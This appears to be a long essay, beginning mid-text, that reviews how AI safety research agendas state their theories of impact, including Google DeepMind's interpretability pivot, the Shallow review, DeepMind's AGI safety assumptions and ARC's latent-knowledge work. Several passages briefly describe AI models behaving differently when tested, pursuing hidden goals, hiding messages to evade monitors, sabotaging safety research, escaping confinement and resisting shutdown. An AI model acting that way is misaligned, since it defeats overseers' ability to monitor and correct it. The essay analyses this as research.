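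The first route replaces one of the most ambitious hopes on the 2022 longlist. Gathering enough evidence about one incident is far easier than clearing a model in an audit, which requires showing that nothing dangerous exists anywhere inside it. The route still depends on someone catching the model misbehaving and on decision-makers responding to the evidence. According to the post, even good evidence would not be enough by itself.

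The companion post is also more candid about weaknesses than the longlist. It warns that developers would need to see significant success from methods for influencing training before changing their systems, and that researchers must always compare these methods with simply getting better data.

The team says that interpretability is good at qualitative insight and weak at complete or precise explanation, so it selected theories of impact that do not need high confidence. It makes sense for the team to work where its skills are useful, but this also means that the theories partly follow from the tools it already had. A group with the same concern about AI but no history in interpretability might have chosen different theories.

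### What changed the team's mind

The team announced the cutback nine months before the December posts, so the posts cannot have prompted it. Good arguments had not been enough on their own either. The team thanks Rohin Shah, a colleague at Google DeepMind, for "being right about many of these points well before we were", and Segerie had published his comparison with simpler methods in 2023.

The failed experiments probably did more to change the team's direction. The team writes that without studying proxy tasks, it would have struggled to reach its conclusion about SAEs with any confidence. Nanda told Marks that the harmful-prompts result was only one factor. Several other practical tasks had also gone badly, he said, defects in SAEs kept surfacing, and the few successes felt niche or contrived. If the technique were as good as people hoped, he wrote, "it really should not be this hard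 to find good use cases".

But the team ran those experiments because it had stopped asking whether it was on course to decompose a model completely and started asking what it could do with the technique. In a talk the day after the December posts appeared, Nanda said that he had learned little in the first half of 2024, while the team was trying to improve its reconstruction scores. Asking what the technique could do was reasoning about impact, even though the team had not yet published that reasoning as a chain of steps. The most plausible reading is that thinking about impact shaped the choice of test, and the results then led to the cutback.

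The team chose its new direction partly because models had become more capable. Researchers had predicted for years that models would behave differently when tested, but according to the team, nobody had observed more than minor signs of this before 2025. Even a team with an excellent theory of impact could not have studied the behaviour in a real model in 2022.

All of this rests on the team's own account, and as the choice-blindness experiments showed, people can give detailed and sincere explanations of choices they never made. The team reports a prediction that failed, which makes its account more credible because people have little reason to invent failed predictions. But the new question, the bad results and the better models all arrived within about two years, and no second team went through the same period without one of them, so it is hard to tell which caused the change. According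 to the post, the strongest argument for the new approach is now that it seems to have more impact, which is a reason to continue with it but doesn't explain why the team adopted it.

Other researchers saw much of the same evidence and drew a different conclusion. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days after the December posts, Leo Gao (2025) defended the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He argued that researchers were finding simpler and more faithful accounts of the circuits inside models, and that such understanding makes it much easier to work out what is actually going on. A commenter on the post asked what the understanding would enable, and doubted that anyone could hold all the detail of an advanced AI system in their head. How researchers responded to the disappointing results depended partly on what they thought interpretability was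 for.

### Newton, Darwin and Galileo

The most popular kind of objection to the new approach was that it would have ruled out great science. A commenter named in the thread as Richard argued under the December post that hardly anyone could have written a theory of change for the greatest breakthroughs before they happened. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. The commenter is almost certainly Richard Ngo, because he describes "coalitional agency", a theory Ngo has been developing, as his own. Ngo also made a similar argument under Segerie's post.

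Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that such work could substantially reduce the risk from AI. Ngo did not deny that it might, but thought this would involve "getting lucky", and that only principled attempts to understand intelligence were robustly positive. Shah answered that almost any action could backfire, and that the whole body of work should be judged by its expected effect. They did not resolve the disagreement. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous.

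In its reply, the team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to continue with it, though its members disagree about how much to prioritise it. Its claim is about what the next researcher to join the field should work on. The team expects curiosity-driven work to attract too many people because researchers enjoy it most, but finds it hard to tell how crowded ambitious reverse-engineering is.

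David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, gave a gentler version of the objection at a workshop that month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) describes how Venetian glassmakers had practical success with spectacles, and how Galileo impressed the city's senators by spotting distant ships with his telescope. Galileo then turned the telescope from ships to the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter.

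A reader objected that this was more than idle curiosity, since Galileo had long thought about the major scientific questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited the text. With that correction, the example supports research that has a clear question and a way to recognise an answer. Galileo had both, but no theory of how the answer would benefit anyone. The team's exploratory projects allow this kind of work, but two weeks is probably too short for a question as large as his.

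The team's own showcase, the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, is better evidence for curiosity-driven research. Google DeepMind reports in the same post that the work began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, rather than with a theory of impact that led to a proxy task. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end, but not particularly helpful along the way. Researchers on another project he supervised spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before they found anything they could test.

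The team answers that most researchers should not copy Lindsey's group, because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where interesting discoveries are easy to make. The point about access is convincing, but the one about judgement is harder to use because researchers can't easily tell in advance whether their own judgement is that good.

### When the score replaces the understanding

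In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a blogger who signs himself Yogesh raises a different problem. He argues that under the new approach, researchers who study a model's internals have to compete on a safety metric with people who look only at its behaviour, even though studying the internals takes extra work. The projects that survive are then the ones that improve the metric, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. He thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

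The December post had already covered part of this. A proxy task can test understanding, for example when one group trains a model to have a hidden goal and a second group, which does not know the goal, tries to discover it. Researchers can also use their explanation of a model to predict what will happen when they change something inside it. If the prediction fails, the explanation was wrong, which they might never have discovered just by examining it.

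That answers the claim that metrics and understanding must conflict, but not the worry that they will in practice. The team admits in a footnote that investigators in the hidden-goal exercise had access to the training data, and that some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for suspicious documents. People could therefore succeed at a task meant to test understanding without understanding much about the model. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025) took a middle position, arguing that the pragmatic and ambitious camps had each grasped something important and missed something.

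Later work by the team, now called the Language Model Interpretability team, gives an early indication of where the new approach leads. In 2026 Google DeepMind began publishing a series of the team's informal research updates. One reports a surprising finding about what causes most of the safety-relevant properties of Gemini, Google's main family of models. A follow-up that Engels worked on attributes many of these properties to supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate example responses, and considers filtering out some of the examples. This helps developers understand why a model behaves as it does and which part of its training they might change, but it does not explain how the network produces the behaviour, which is what the team originally set out to learn.

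## Field-wide reviews that record each agenda's theory of impact

Nanda's longlist covered only interpretability. Comparing interpretability with other research requires a theory of impact for every agenda in the field. A few people have tried to write them all down, including for agendas they have never worked on. The largest attempt is the "Shallow review" of technical AI safety, which appeared in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

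### Two hours per agenda

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers work from the year to 30 November 2025. The reviewers call it shallow because they specialise in almost none of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. They used only public information. Arb Research collected more than 2,000 links to papers, organisations and posts, and included about 700 in the review.

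The reviewers used language models to filter the links and guess which agenda each belonged to. This missed things, so they also went through the filtered links by hand. Ten friends in AI safety read a draft, and the reviewers then asked 50 researchers to quickly check the parts within their expertise.

The entries follow a template. They start with a short summary and a theory of change, then label the kind of research and the problems it might help with, and then list names, critiques, funders, an estimate of staff numbers and papers. Many entries lack one or two of these fields.

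The "target case" label shows how hard alignment would have to be for the agenda to matter, and each label combines several assumptions. In the optimistic case, which the entries call "average", a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning and models find it hard to deceive people without practice. In the worst case, power-seeking is widespread and models hide messages in ordinary text.

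### Whose theories they are

The reviewers appear to have written most of the theories of change themselves, rather than getting them from the researchers behind each agenda.

The 2023 edition shows this most clearly. A co-author signing as Gavin included an entry on "prosaic alignment", the routine training that makes chatbots helpful and polite, with lines headed "Imputed assumptions" and "Theory of change (steelman)". A steelman is the strongest case for someone else's position. He named Anthropic, OpenAI and others as practitioners but said he had not seen any of them state the theory. Other entries also contain the reviewers' own wording. In the 2023 theory of change for testing models' capabilities, AI developers would be better informed and would hopefully "extrapolate and eventually panic".

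Other entries use the researchers' own words. The 2023 entry on overseeing a model's written reasoning quotes the agenda's theory of change, and the 2025 entry on brain-like AGI links to Steven Byrnes's published plan for his work.

Researchers have also corrected entries. In 2024 the reviewers labelled Alex Altair's research group "worst-case". Altair replied that this was "definitely not" right and that "pessimistic", the middle category, was closer. He also rejected one of the problems they had said his work might help with, and specified that he had two staff, after they had estimated one to ten. The reviewers made the changes. Some of the 50 researchers consulted in 2025 may have caught similar mistakes before publication, but a reader can't tell which entries they checked.

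The 2025 entry on AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked approaches to alignment, had a more embarrassing error. A commenter, apparently from the company, pointed out that the entry linked to the correct three papers but gave them titles that did not exist. It also cited a critique that did not seem to exist, with a placeholder instead of a link. The commenter suspected that a language model had made up the titles and the critique, and did not know how many other entries had the same problem. The entry now lists three papers with named authors and no critique.

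When another reader asked how much of the review AI had written, the team replied that it had written the whole review itself and pointed to its methods note. The note says the team gave language models one simple task at a time, including extracting details of papers, and watched the results closely. The review still included the invented titles. They don't show that a language model wrote any of the theories of change, but a subtly wrong account of why somebody does their research is much harder to catch than a made-up title.

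### One theory of change for six agendas

Six of the 2025 entries come under the heading "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour by trial and error. They share a single theory of change. It consists almost entirely of assumptions, a dozen in all:

1. Language models do not seem very dangerous.
2. They might scale up to AGI.
3. Things are generally smooth, with no sudden jumps.
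4. The relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment.
5. Training does not produce "mesa-optimisers", models that pursue goals of their own.
6. Models find it hard to deceive people without practice.
7. Models learn fundamentally humanlike concepts.
8. Models do not simulate agents that have their own aims.
9. Because the training data are noisy, they do not rule out human preferences.
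10. Alignment is a superficial feature of a model.
11. Training a model to do what people want also teaches it to avoid what they don't want.
12. Perhaps people can partly see what a model is thinking.

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website repeats this text word for word on the agendas' separate pages: *Inference-time* (2025), which covers steering a model while it runs, and *Inoculation prompting* (2025).

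Nine of the twelve assumptions come from the 2023 entry on prosaic alignment, which listed them under "Imputed assumptions". In 2025 the reviewers changed the heading to "General theory of change" and put the text in quotation marks. A reader of only the 2025 edition could reasonably think that the practitioners had stated these assumptions about their own work.

This assumption list is longer and franker than anything on Nanda's longlist, and researchers can test parts of it now. For example, the reviewers' entry on monitoring models' reasoning lists several papers that question whether written reasoning is faithful, which bears on assumption 12. Other assumptions are too vague to test, such as the one that things are "generally smooth".

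The reviewers also don't mark which assumptions are necessary. If all twelve were necessary and independent, and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that they all held would be 0.9¹², or about 28%. But developers could probably benefit from some of these methods even if language models never scale to AGI, so that figure may be far too low.

The list is little help in choosing among the six agendas because it is the same for all of them. In inoculation prompting, developers prompt a model to misbehave mildly during training so that mild misbehaviour doesn't make it more inclined to misbehave in general. The method depends on mild misbehaviour spreading in this way and on the prompt stopping it, both of which researchers can test on present models. The idea appears only in the entry's summary, not in its theory of change.

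If the six agendas share premises, funding all of them would spread a funder's risk less than it seems to, as with Nanda's theories. But the reviewers attributed these assumptions to the agendas, so the overlap may come partly from how the reviewers grouped the work.

### How many theories name something to check

The 2025 edition has 74 entries, excluding those on AI companies. At least 72 have a theory of change, including six that share one. Coverage is this high because of the template, so it does not show that 72 groups of researchers had written down how their work would reduce risk.

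The entry on AI control has no theory of change. Control researchers design ways to get useful work out of an AI system safely even if it is trying to undermine its overseers. The entry's summary opens with the assumption that early powerful systems are misaligned and trying to undermine their overseers, so it states its main premise more openly than most theories of change in the review.

Of the 66 entries with a theory of their own, only four clearly meet a strict standard, which is to present something as a condition of the plan that researchers could test on existing models:

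- Monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on the reasoning staying faithful and on training not teaching the model to obscure it.
- Character training, which shapes a model's personality, will benefit from a better understanding of "persona space" if such a structure exists.
- Extracting latent knowledge works if researchers can translate what a model knows directly from its internals.
- Work on heuristic explanations aims to predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as one could by sampling those outputs.

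The fourth is the most precise, because it specifies what the method has to beat. A more lenient reader would count more entries, including those that state a testable claim as fact. For instance, the theory of change for research on models' values starts from the claim that coherent value systems emerge as models get larger. Critics can test this claim, but the reviewers don't say it might be false.

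The entry on guaranteed-safe AI, which aims for AI outputs with formal guarantees, narrowly misses the standard. The reviewers note that success requires researchers to "solve ontology", roughly the problem of matching an AI system's concepts to human ones, but they give no test for whether anyone has done so.

Four of the entries on evaluations have a different kind of condition, about the danger itself. For example, if models can hide messages in their outputs, they could evade monitoring. An evaluation can settle whether models have that ability, but the result reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. Only three of the 66 theories mention AI labs, although the labs would have to adopt most of these methods.

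The theories of change also don't seem to change much in response to evidence. The reviewers include Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders among the critiques of sparse coding, the agenda that covers that technique. But the agenda's theory of change is still that researchers will split a model's activations into basic components and then identify deception. The reviewers list 44 papers and posts under sparse coding and three under pragmatic interpretability, the approach Google DeepMind's team moved to.

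### Counting agendas by problem

The reviewers also labelled agendas using 13 problems from a 2023 list by David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad. They call these problems "orthodox" because each is a core challenge or assumption in one particular view of the field. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives the number of agendas for each:

| Problem | Agendas |
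|---|---|
| Goals that a model learns in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence could hack software that supervises it | 13 |
| AI systems with different final goals would seek similar means, such as resources | 8 |
| A confined AI might escape | 8 |
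| An AI pursuing a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or correction | 6 |
| Ways of preventing catastrophe may be unfair or concentrate power | 4 |
| Humans may be unable to bargain meaningfully with a superintelligence | 3 |
| Humanlike minds and goals are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Preventing catastrophe may itself require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
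| Plans that would work may be too complex for humans to understand | 0 |

An agenda can count towards several problems. The labels are probably most useful for finding agendas to read about. For example, someone worried about AI systems that resist shutdown can use them to find six. The totals are much less useful for measuring the field's priorities.

The number of agendas on a problem doesn't show how many people work on each one. The 29 agendas on goals that fail to carry over to new situations include research on human inductive biases, which looks for ways to make AI systems learn as people do and has an estimated four full-time workers. They also include reverse engineering neural networks, which has 100 to 200.

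The totals also depend on how the reviewers separated the agendas, several of which they split or merged as they worked. They divided interpretability into 14 entries, ten of which have the label for that same problem. If they had counted interpretability as one agenda, the problem's total would have fallen from 29 to 20. The totals for fooling supervisors and specifying values would also have fallen to about 20, which would have eliminated the lead.

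Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* describes the labels as the reviewers' "best guess" about which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded. Some guesses are debatable. For example, data poisoning defence, which stops attackers from planting harmful examples in training data, is one of the three agendas labelled for the danger that someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first. Governance research is more obviously connected to that danger, but the review excludes it.

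That exclusion probably explains the zero as well. In 2024 the reviewers left out the problem of incomprehensibly complex plans because it was largely outside the review's scope. A different reviewer might also have labeled debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help people judge claims they can't easily check, as addressing that problem. The zero is therefore poor evidence that nobody is working on it.

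### Three other designs

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland organised *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022) mainly by research group. They explained what each group was doing and why, and gave their opinion of each approach. They expected to get some things wrong and hoped readers would correct them. The title makes it clear whose interpretation it is, which the Shallow review's template does not. Organising by group helps readers deciding where to apply for a job, though it can obscure assumptions that several groups share.

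The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) covered fewer agendas in more depth. For example, it modelled what iterated amplification needs to succeed. In that method, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for AI assistants. Developers then train a new model to imitate the person and assistants together, use copies of it as the next assistants, and repeat. For this to produce a safe and useful system, people must be able to split hard questions into easier ones, each round of training must preserve the system's good behaviour, and the result must compete with AI built less carefully.

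MTAIR's diagrams connect conditions like these to the outcomes that depend on them, much as a safety case connects claims. A reader who doubts one condition can follow the links to see what else that doubt affects, which isn't possible with the Shallow review's one-paragraph theories. But building a model like this takes too much labour to do for 74 agendas at two hours each.

For its *Big Picture AI Safety* project (2024), the research organisation FAR AI interviewed 17 experts about how they expected advanced AI to develop and what could go wrong, and asked them for a theory of change. Because the experts answered directly, it is largely clear whose views the project records. Their answers may still be post hoc, since most people invited to such an interview chose their research long before.

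### Whether anyone used them to decide

The Shallow review aims to influence decisions. In 2023 Gavin argued that people cannot improve how the field allocates its resources without knowing the current allocation, although he was not primarily trying to direct donations. The 2024 edition also aimed to help funders see what was already funded. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) paid for the 2025 edition, so at least one funder thought the review worth having, but this doesn't show that the review changed any of its grants.

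The 2023 edition included some advice on allocation. Gavin suggested, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability probably had enough people by then. He estimated that about 80 people were working on its most ambitious form. The 2025 estimate for reverse engineering, the closest equivalent, was 100 to 200. Both numbers are rough and the categories differ slightly, but they are not evidence that researchers left the area on his advice.

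Readers' comments suggest that people mainly use the review to look things up. One wrote that it helps them understand the layout of the field every year. Altair wanted the entry to use his group's current name so people could find it. Another reader, who had already moved from AI governance to technical alignment, called it "game-changing" to have the whole field in one place. None of these readers said that a theory of change had altered their plans.

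## Google DeepMind's five stated assumptions about AGI safety

The reviewers appear to have worded most of the theories of change in the Shallow review themselves. In April 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published the assumptions behind their own plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company intends to stop AGI from causing harm on a scale that would significantly hurt humanity. Rohin Shah, the lead author, had questioned the case for audits under Nanda's longlist, and Nanda is one of the 29 co-authors.

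The plan covers both people who misuse a capable model and a model that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. Developers start addressing the second danger with "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge answers that people can't judge alone, for example through debate between two copies of a model. Developers then train the model on these judgements, look for situations where it might still go wrong, and monitor it in case the training fails.

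Five assumptions about how AGI will arrive support the plan:

| Assumption | What rests on it | Stated consequence if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | Methods designed for systems that learn from data | If progress stalls, the danger shrinks too; if a new paradigm takes over, the team must rethink the plan |
| There is no human ceiling on capability | Using AI to supervise AI | None given |
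| Timelines are uncertain, and may be short | Methods that developers can apply at short notice | None given |
| Progress may accelerate | Using AI to speed up safety research | None given |
| Progress is approximately continuous | Testing the plan on each generation of models and leaving more distant dangers for later | Safety margins must widen, eventually beyond what anyone can afford |

The paper's opening summary lists only four of the five assumptions. It omits the first, that the current AI paradigm will continue, although a new paradigm would undo much of the plan.

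### A paradigm with loose edges

Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm as scaling up computing power and data, using learning and search to turn them into capabilities, and finding algorithms that use these inputs more efficiently. Their evidence that this will continue covers only the period to 2030. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. They cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which examined electricity, chips, data and processing delays, and concluded that a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's was feasible by 2030. They also argue that no rival approach has comparable funding, trained staff or results.

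Soon after publication, Filan (2025) interviewed Samuel Albanie, who contributed mainly to this part of the paper, in episode 45 of the podcast AXRP. Filan asked whether abandoning transformers, the network design behind today's language models, would violate the assumption. Albanie said it would not, and thought that even evolutionary search could fit. Creating AI by copying human brains would not fit. Filan pointed out that a more specific assumption is harder to believe but justifies more research directions. This assumption is broad enough to remain true through most surprises, so it is little help in predicting which methods will still work in five years.

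Of the five assumptions, this one has the best explanation of what follows if it fails, because the paper distinguishes two ways it could be wrong. If progress stalls before models become dangerous, much of the research loses its relevance, but it is also less needed. If another paradigm replaces the current one, many of the plans no longer apply. Outsiders can track the growth of computing power and capabilities, but the paper gives no figure at which progress would count as stalled.

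### Two assumptions that are hard to refute

Google DeepMind's first argument that AI progress won't stop at the human level is that AI already surpasses people at some narrow tasks. The best chess program has a rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882, which implies that it would score about 98.8% against the strongest player in history. AI also predicts the structure of proteins better than any scientist. DeepMind adds that AI systems are becoming more general. It also looked for a principled reason why progress would stop at the human level and found none, though it calls this last piece of evidence "somewhat anecdotal".

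Researchers can check the assumption one task at a time. Much of the plan depends on it, because amplified oversight is for models whose work people can't judge unaided. The paper does not explain how the plan would change if the assumption were false. The plan would probably still be useful, because even human-level AI, running in large numbers and at high speed, could achieve things that people can't, as the paper also notes.

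The assumption that nobody knows when AGI will arrive is harder to test, because hardly any finding before 2030 could refute it. The authors think it plausible that by 2030 an AI system will match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They support the assumption by showing that forecasts vary widely and keep changing. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

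Only half of the assumption, that AGI might come soon, has much effect on the research plan. Because of it, Google DeepMind focuses on methods that fit into present-day AI development and leaves out slower research, such as applying formal mathematical methods to AI. Evidence that AGI was decades away would weaken that choice. Filan asked whether the assumption also included long timelines, and Albanie replied that this was one reason the team kept a varied set of projects.

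Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that AGI is too loosely defined for scientists to evaluate claims about it rigorously. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a strict definition was not central to the argument and that the approach could work with several definitions. That is a reasonable defence of the safety measures, which don't depend on a label, but the forecast that AGI may arrive by 2030 does need a definition. The 99th-percentile standard provides one, though someone still has to decide who counts as skilled. Albanie suggested that skilled jugglers might be people who can keep three balls in the air.

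### Fast progress without jumps

Shah and colleagues assume only that acceleration is plausible. If AI systems automate research, they could build better AI systems, which would then do more research. Whether this loop speeds up depends on a ratio, r, that compares the progress gained from extra research effort with how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In a simple model with fully automated research and fixed computing power, progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

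The paper's evidence is inconclusive. The best data come from computer chess, where r is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other areas of software, the median estimates are above 1, but the difference from 1 is not statistically significant. Economists also disagree, and one of those cited thinks a rapid acceleration of economic growth is at least a century away. This evidence is enough to call acceleration plausible, but almost any estimate of r that wasn't far below 1 would be enough for that.

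The continuity assumption is that general capabilities won't make large jumps when computing power, data and research effort grow gradually. It doesn't limit how much capabilities can improve in a month, because AI that does research would add to the research effort. DeepMind's approach can tolerate surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. Of these three limits, the paper comes closest to defining a threshold for size, where the main concern is a model that goes from guessing to over 90% accuracy on a task in one step of scaling.

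The DeepMind team found only a few such cases, including GPT-3 on mathematical word problems, and the two they describe each involved roughly a tenfold increase in computing power. Scores on broad benchmarks change more steadily. One study could extrapolate them across a tenfold increase with an error of up to 20 percentage points, so unwelcome surprises are still possible. Other researchers have argued that many apparent jumps disappear when performance is measured on a smoother scale. The DeepMind team concedes that this may be hindsight, since people tend to find the smoother scale after seeing the jump.

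Of the five assumptions, this one comes closest to passing all four tests. The paper describes what would count against it, researchers can compare it with each new model, and the whole strategy of testing and adjusting depends on it. The authors also think they would very likely have missed some major problem if a single step led from chatbots to AI that could replace all human work, but they don't commit to any particular action if a smaller jump occurs.

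### Acceleration and continuity in 2026

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. It reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had risen around 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress has been fairly steady since that one speedup.

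The continuity assumption concerns inputs, so it does not quite predict a steady rise per year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that allow a rough comparison. Training computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year. Algorithmic efficiency, which rises as reaching a given capability takes less computing power, has roughly tripled each year. A 1% increase in either adds about 0.065 points to the index, so together these growth rates imply 16 to 18 points a year, close to what Epoch measured. This fits the assumption, but the comparison is partly circular because the 0.065 comes from Epoch's work on the index. There is also little data on training runs since 2024, and a yearly average can hide jumps between individual models.

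Cunningham and colleagues mainly asked whether AI research can already sustain its own acceleration without more people or computing power. In their calculation, a 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. If each point makes AI research 15% more productive, research effort rises by 0.065 × 15%, or about 1%. They estimate that r is about 1, so this produces another 1% improvement in efficiency, just enough to sustain the feedback loop.

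They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the real gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a 1% improvement leads to only about 0.6% further improvement, and the effect fades. But the gain per point has been increasing, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The result is sensitive to r. They took the growth of algorithmic efficiency from a study of pretraining, the first stage of training a model. Their paper also gives an estimate for all stages, which is tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure, r rises to about 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the 9% estimate exceeds it. Faster growth in research effort would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown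 100-fold in six months.

This gives Google DeepMind a quantity to track and a level at which to worry, both of which its own list lacks, though it could not refute an assumption that acceleration is merely plausible. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might improve rapidly at AI research but more slowly at other valuable work. A broad index might then be slow to show that an acceleration had begun.

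### Premises missing from the list

Combining the two assumptions about speed creates a difficulty. Even if progress is smooth relative to research effort, people need time to run an experiment, think about the result and build a safeguard. Filan imagined new safeguards becoming necessary every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie agreed that the plan would then rely heavily on AI to do the safety research, and called this "a fairly foundational component".

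The paper mentions this reliance on AI for safety research as an implication of its assumptions, but does not list the premise that AI will do the research well and honestly. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned model could sabotage such research, and that people may find novel research hard to verify. Sam Bowman of Anthropic is more direct in his blog post *The Checklist*, writing that any adequate safeguards for broadly superhuman models will probably exist only because AI accelerated safety research beforehand.

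Albanie's answer to the problem was that development would have to stop if the team could not become confident enough in its safeguards. But the paper warns that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a careless competitor races ahead. One developer's safeguards against misuse may also achieve little, since an attacker can switch to a less secure model. The paper treats both points as governance matters outside the scope of its plan, although the plan's success depends on them.

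The measures against misuse also require developers to know which abilities are dangerous. Filan borrowed an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which microwaving sand produces a powerful explosive. If users learned something like this from a model before its developers knew about it, the developers would not have trained the model to refuse or told their monitors to look for it. Albanie accepted this and said the team has to keep looking for new threats. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" identifies another premise, that dangerous abilities will arise in frontier models from centralised development. If they arose from several components that anyone could easily rebuild, safeguards on one component would not help.

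Another premise has lost some of its support. The plan sets aside "goal drift", in which a model learns so much while running that its goals change. Shah and colleagues justify this partly by arguing that models are poor at learning new skills on the spot, and cite ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name had scored 97.5% on the original version of ARC-AGI. The score is a good reason to re-examine the premise, especially since Shah and colleagues said that developers should monitor the ability to learn new skills on the spot. It doesn't show that models' goals drift, however, and Shah and colleagues also gave other reasons for the premise, including limits in how current networks reason.

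### Scenarios at Anthropic, limitations at OpenAI

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) plans for three scenarios rather than assuming how hard alignment will be. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques such as learning from human feedback are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, alignment requires substantial further work, and in the pessimistic one it is impossible. A varied research programme can be useful in more than one scenario, so it doesn't depend on a single premise. But Anthropic gave no probabilities and left the question of which scenario is real to future evidence. A very small prediction market, *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?*, put 56% on Anthropic choosing the intermediate scenario and 29% on it making no such statement before 2030. These percentages mean little with so few traders, but the market exists because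 Anthropic had not settled the question.

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes a plan to build an AI system aligned well enough to help solve the remaining alignment problems. The plan relies on alignment research being much easier for people to evaluate than to produce. In its list of limitations, OpenAI admitted that the plan underemphasized robustness and interpretability, and that the company was underinvesting in both. The admission is candid, but OpenAI could fix this shortage by hiring, and the same entry invited researchers to apply.

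The 100-fold increase in computing power for internal coding at OpenAI suggests that AI has since taken on far more of the company's research work. This supports the expectation that models would become useful to researchers, but it does not show how much of the work concerns alignment or whether people can reliably judge the results.

### What writing the list changed

Albanie told Filan that some of Google DeepMind's assumptions had been implicit in its research before the paper listed them. Working through the arguments still persuaded him to give more weight to scenarios of very rapid acceleration and to devote more of his own research to them. He began learning how to protect models from theft and thinking about tools to help decision-makers when they have little time.

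Albanie's account is stronger evidence than a reader's remark that a list was useful, because he named the assumption that affected him and the work it led to. But it comes from only one researcher, soon after the paper came out. When Filan asked whether writing the paper had already changed any plans, Albanie described its value to him but gave no example of a project that Google DeepMind had started or stopped.

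## The Alignment Research Center's agenda and its stated conditions of success

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, works mostly on theory. Its researchers look for methods that would still work on AI systems far more capable than today's. Google DeepMind's plan depends on testing and adjusting methods as models improve, a dependence ARC tries to avoid. ARC's researchers have published several accounts of what their plan needs to succeed, and a former colleague has explained in detail why he doubts it can work.

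### Rejecting methods on paper

ARC is "unsatisfied with an algorithm if we can see any plausible story" about how it eventually fails. Its researchers alternate between two roles. As builders they propose a way to train an AI system, and as breakers they describe a possible system for which the method would fail. The breaker doesn't have to show that such a system is likely.

ARC's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of a camera, the AI may work out that the diamond is gone, and its developers want it to say so. One method is to train it by rewarding correct answers about many situations where people already know the answer. The counterexample is an AI that learns to give whatever answer a person watching the footage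 would believe. It answers every training question correctly, but reports that the diamond is safe when the photograph is in place.

The counterexample shows that the method tacitly assumes that rewarding correct answers teaches an AI to report what it knows. This might be true of real systems, but ARC rejects the method anyway and looks for one that works without that assumption.

This lets researchers consider many ideas quickly, but ARC accepts that it may miss methods that exploit the structure of realistic models. It can also leave little to test. A visitor wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that the problem made sense philosophically but was hard to translate into experiments on current models.

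The rule leads ARC to drop ideas, including most of the approaches in the 2021 report. Under it, ARC no longer has to assume that future AI will happen to learn honesty, but it still has to assume that a method exists that works whether or not it does, and that people can find that method in time.

### A chain built on explanations

ARC's current plan starts from "heuristic explanations", mathematical arguments for why a network behaves as it does. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, Jacob Hilton writes that the aim is to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, which proves that a program behaves correctly. ARC considers proof too strict a standard for neural networks.

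Number theory has a good example of a convincing argument that falls short of proof. Twin primes are pairs such as 11 and 13, and mathematicians believe there are infinitely many. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln n)². These probabilities add up to infinity over all n, so there should be infinitely many pairs. The two events are not independent, since n + 2 is odd whenever n is, but correcting for this doesn't change the conclusion.

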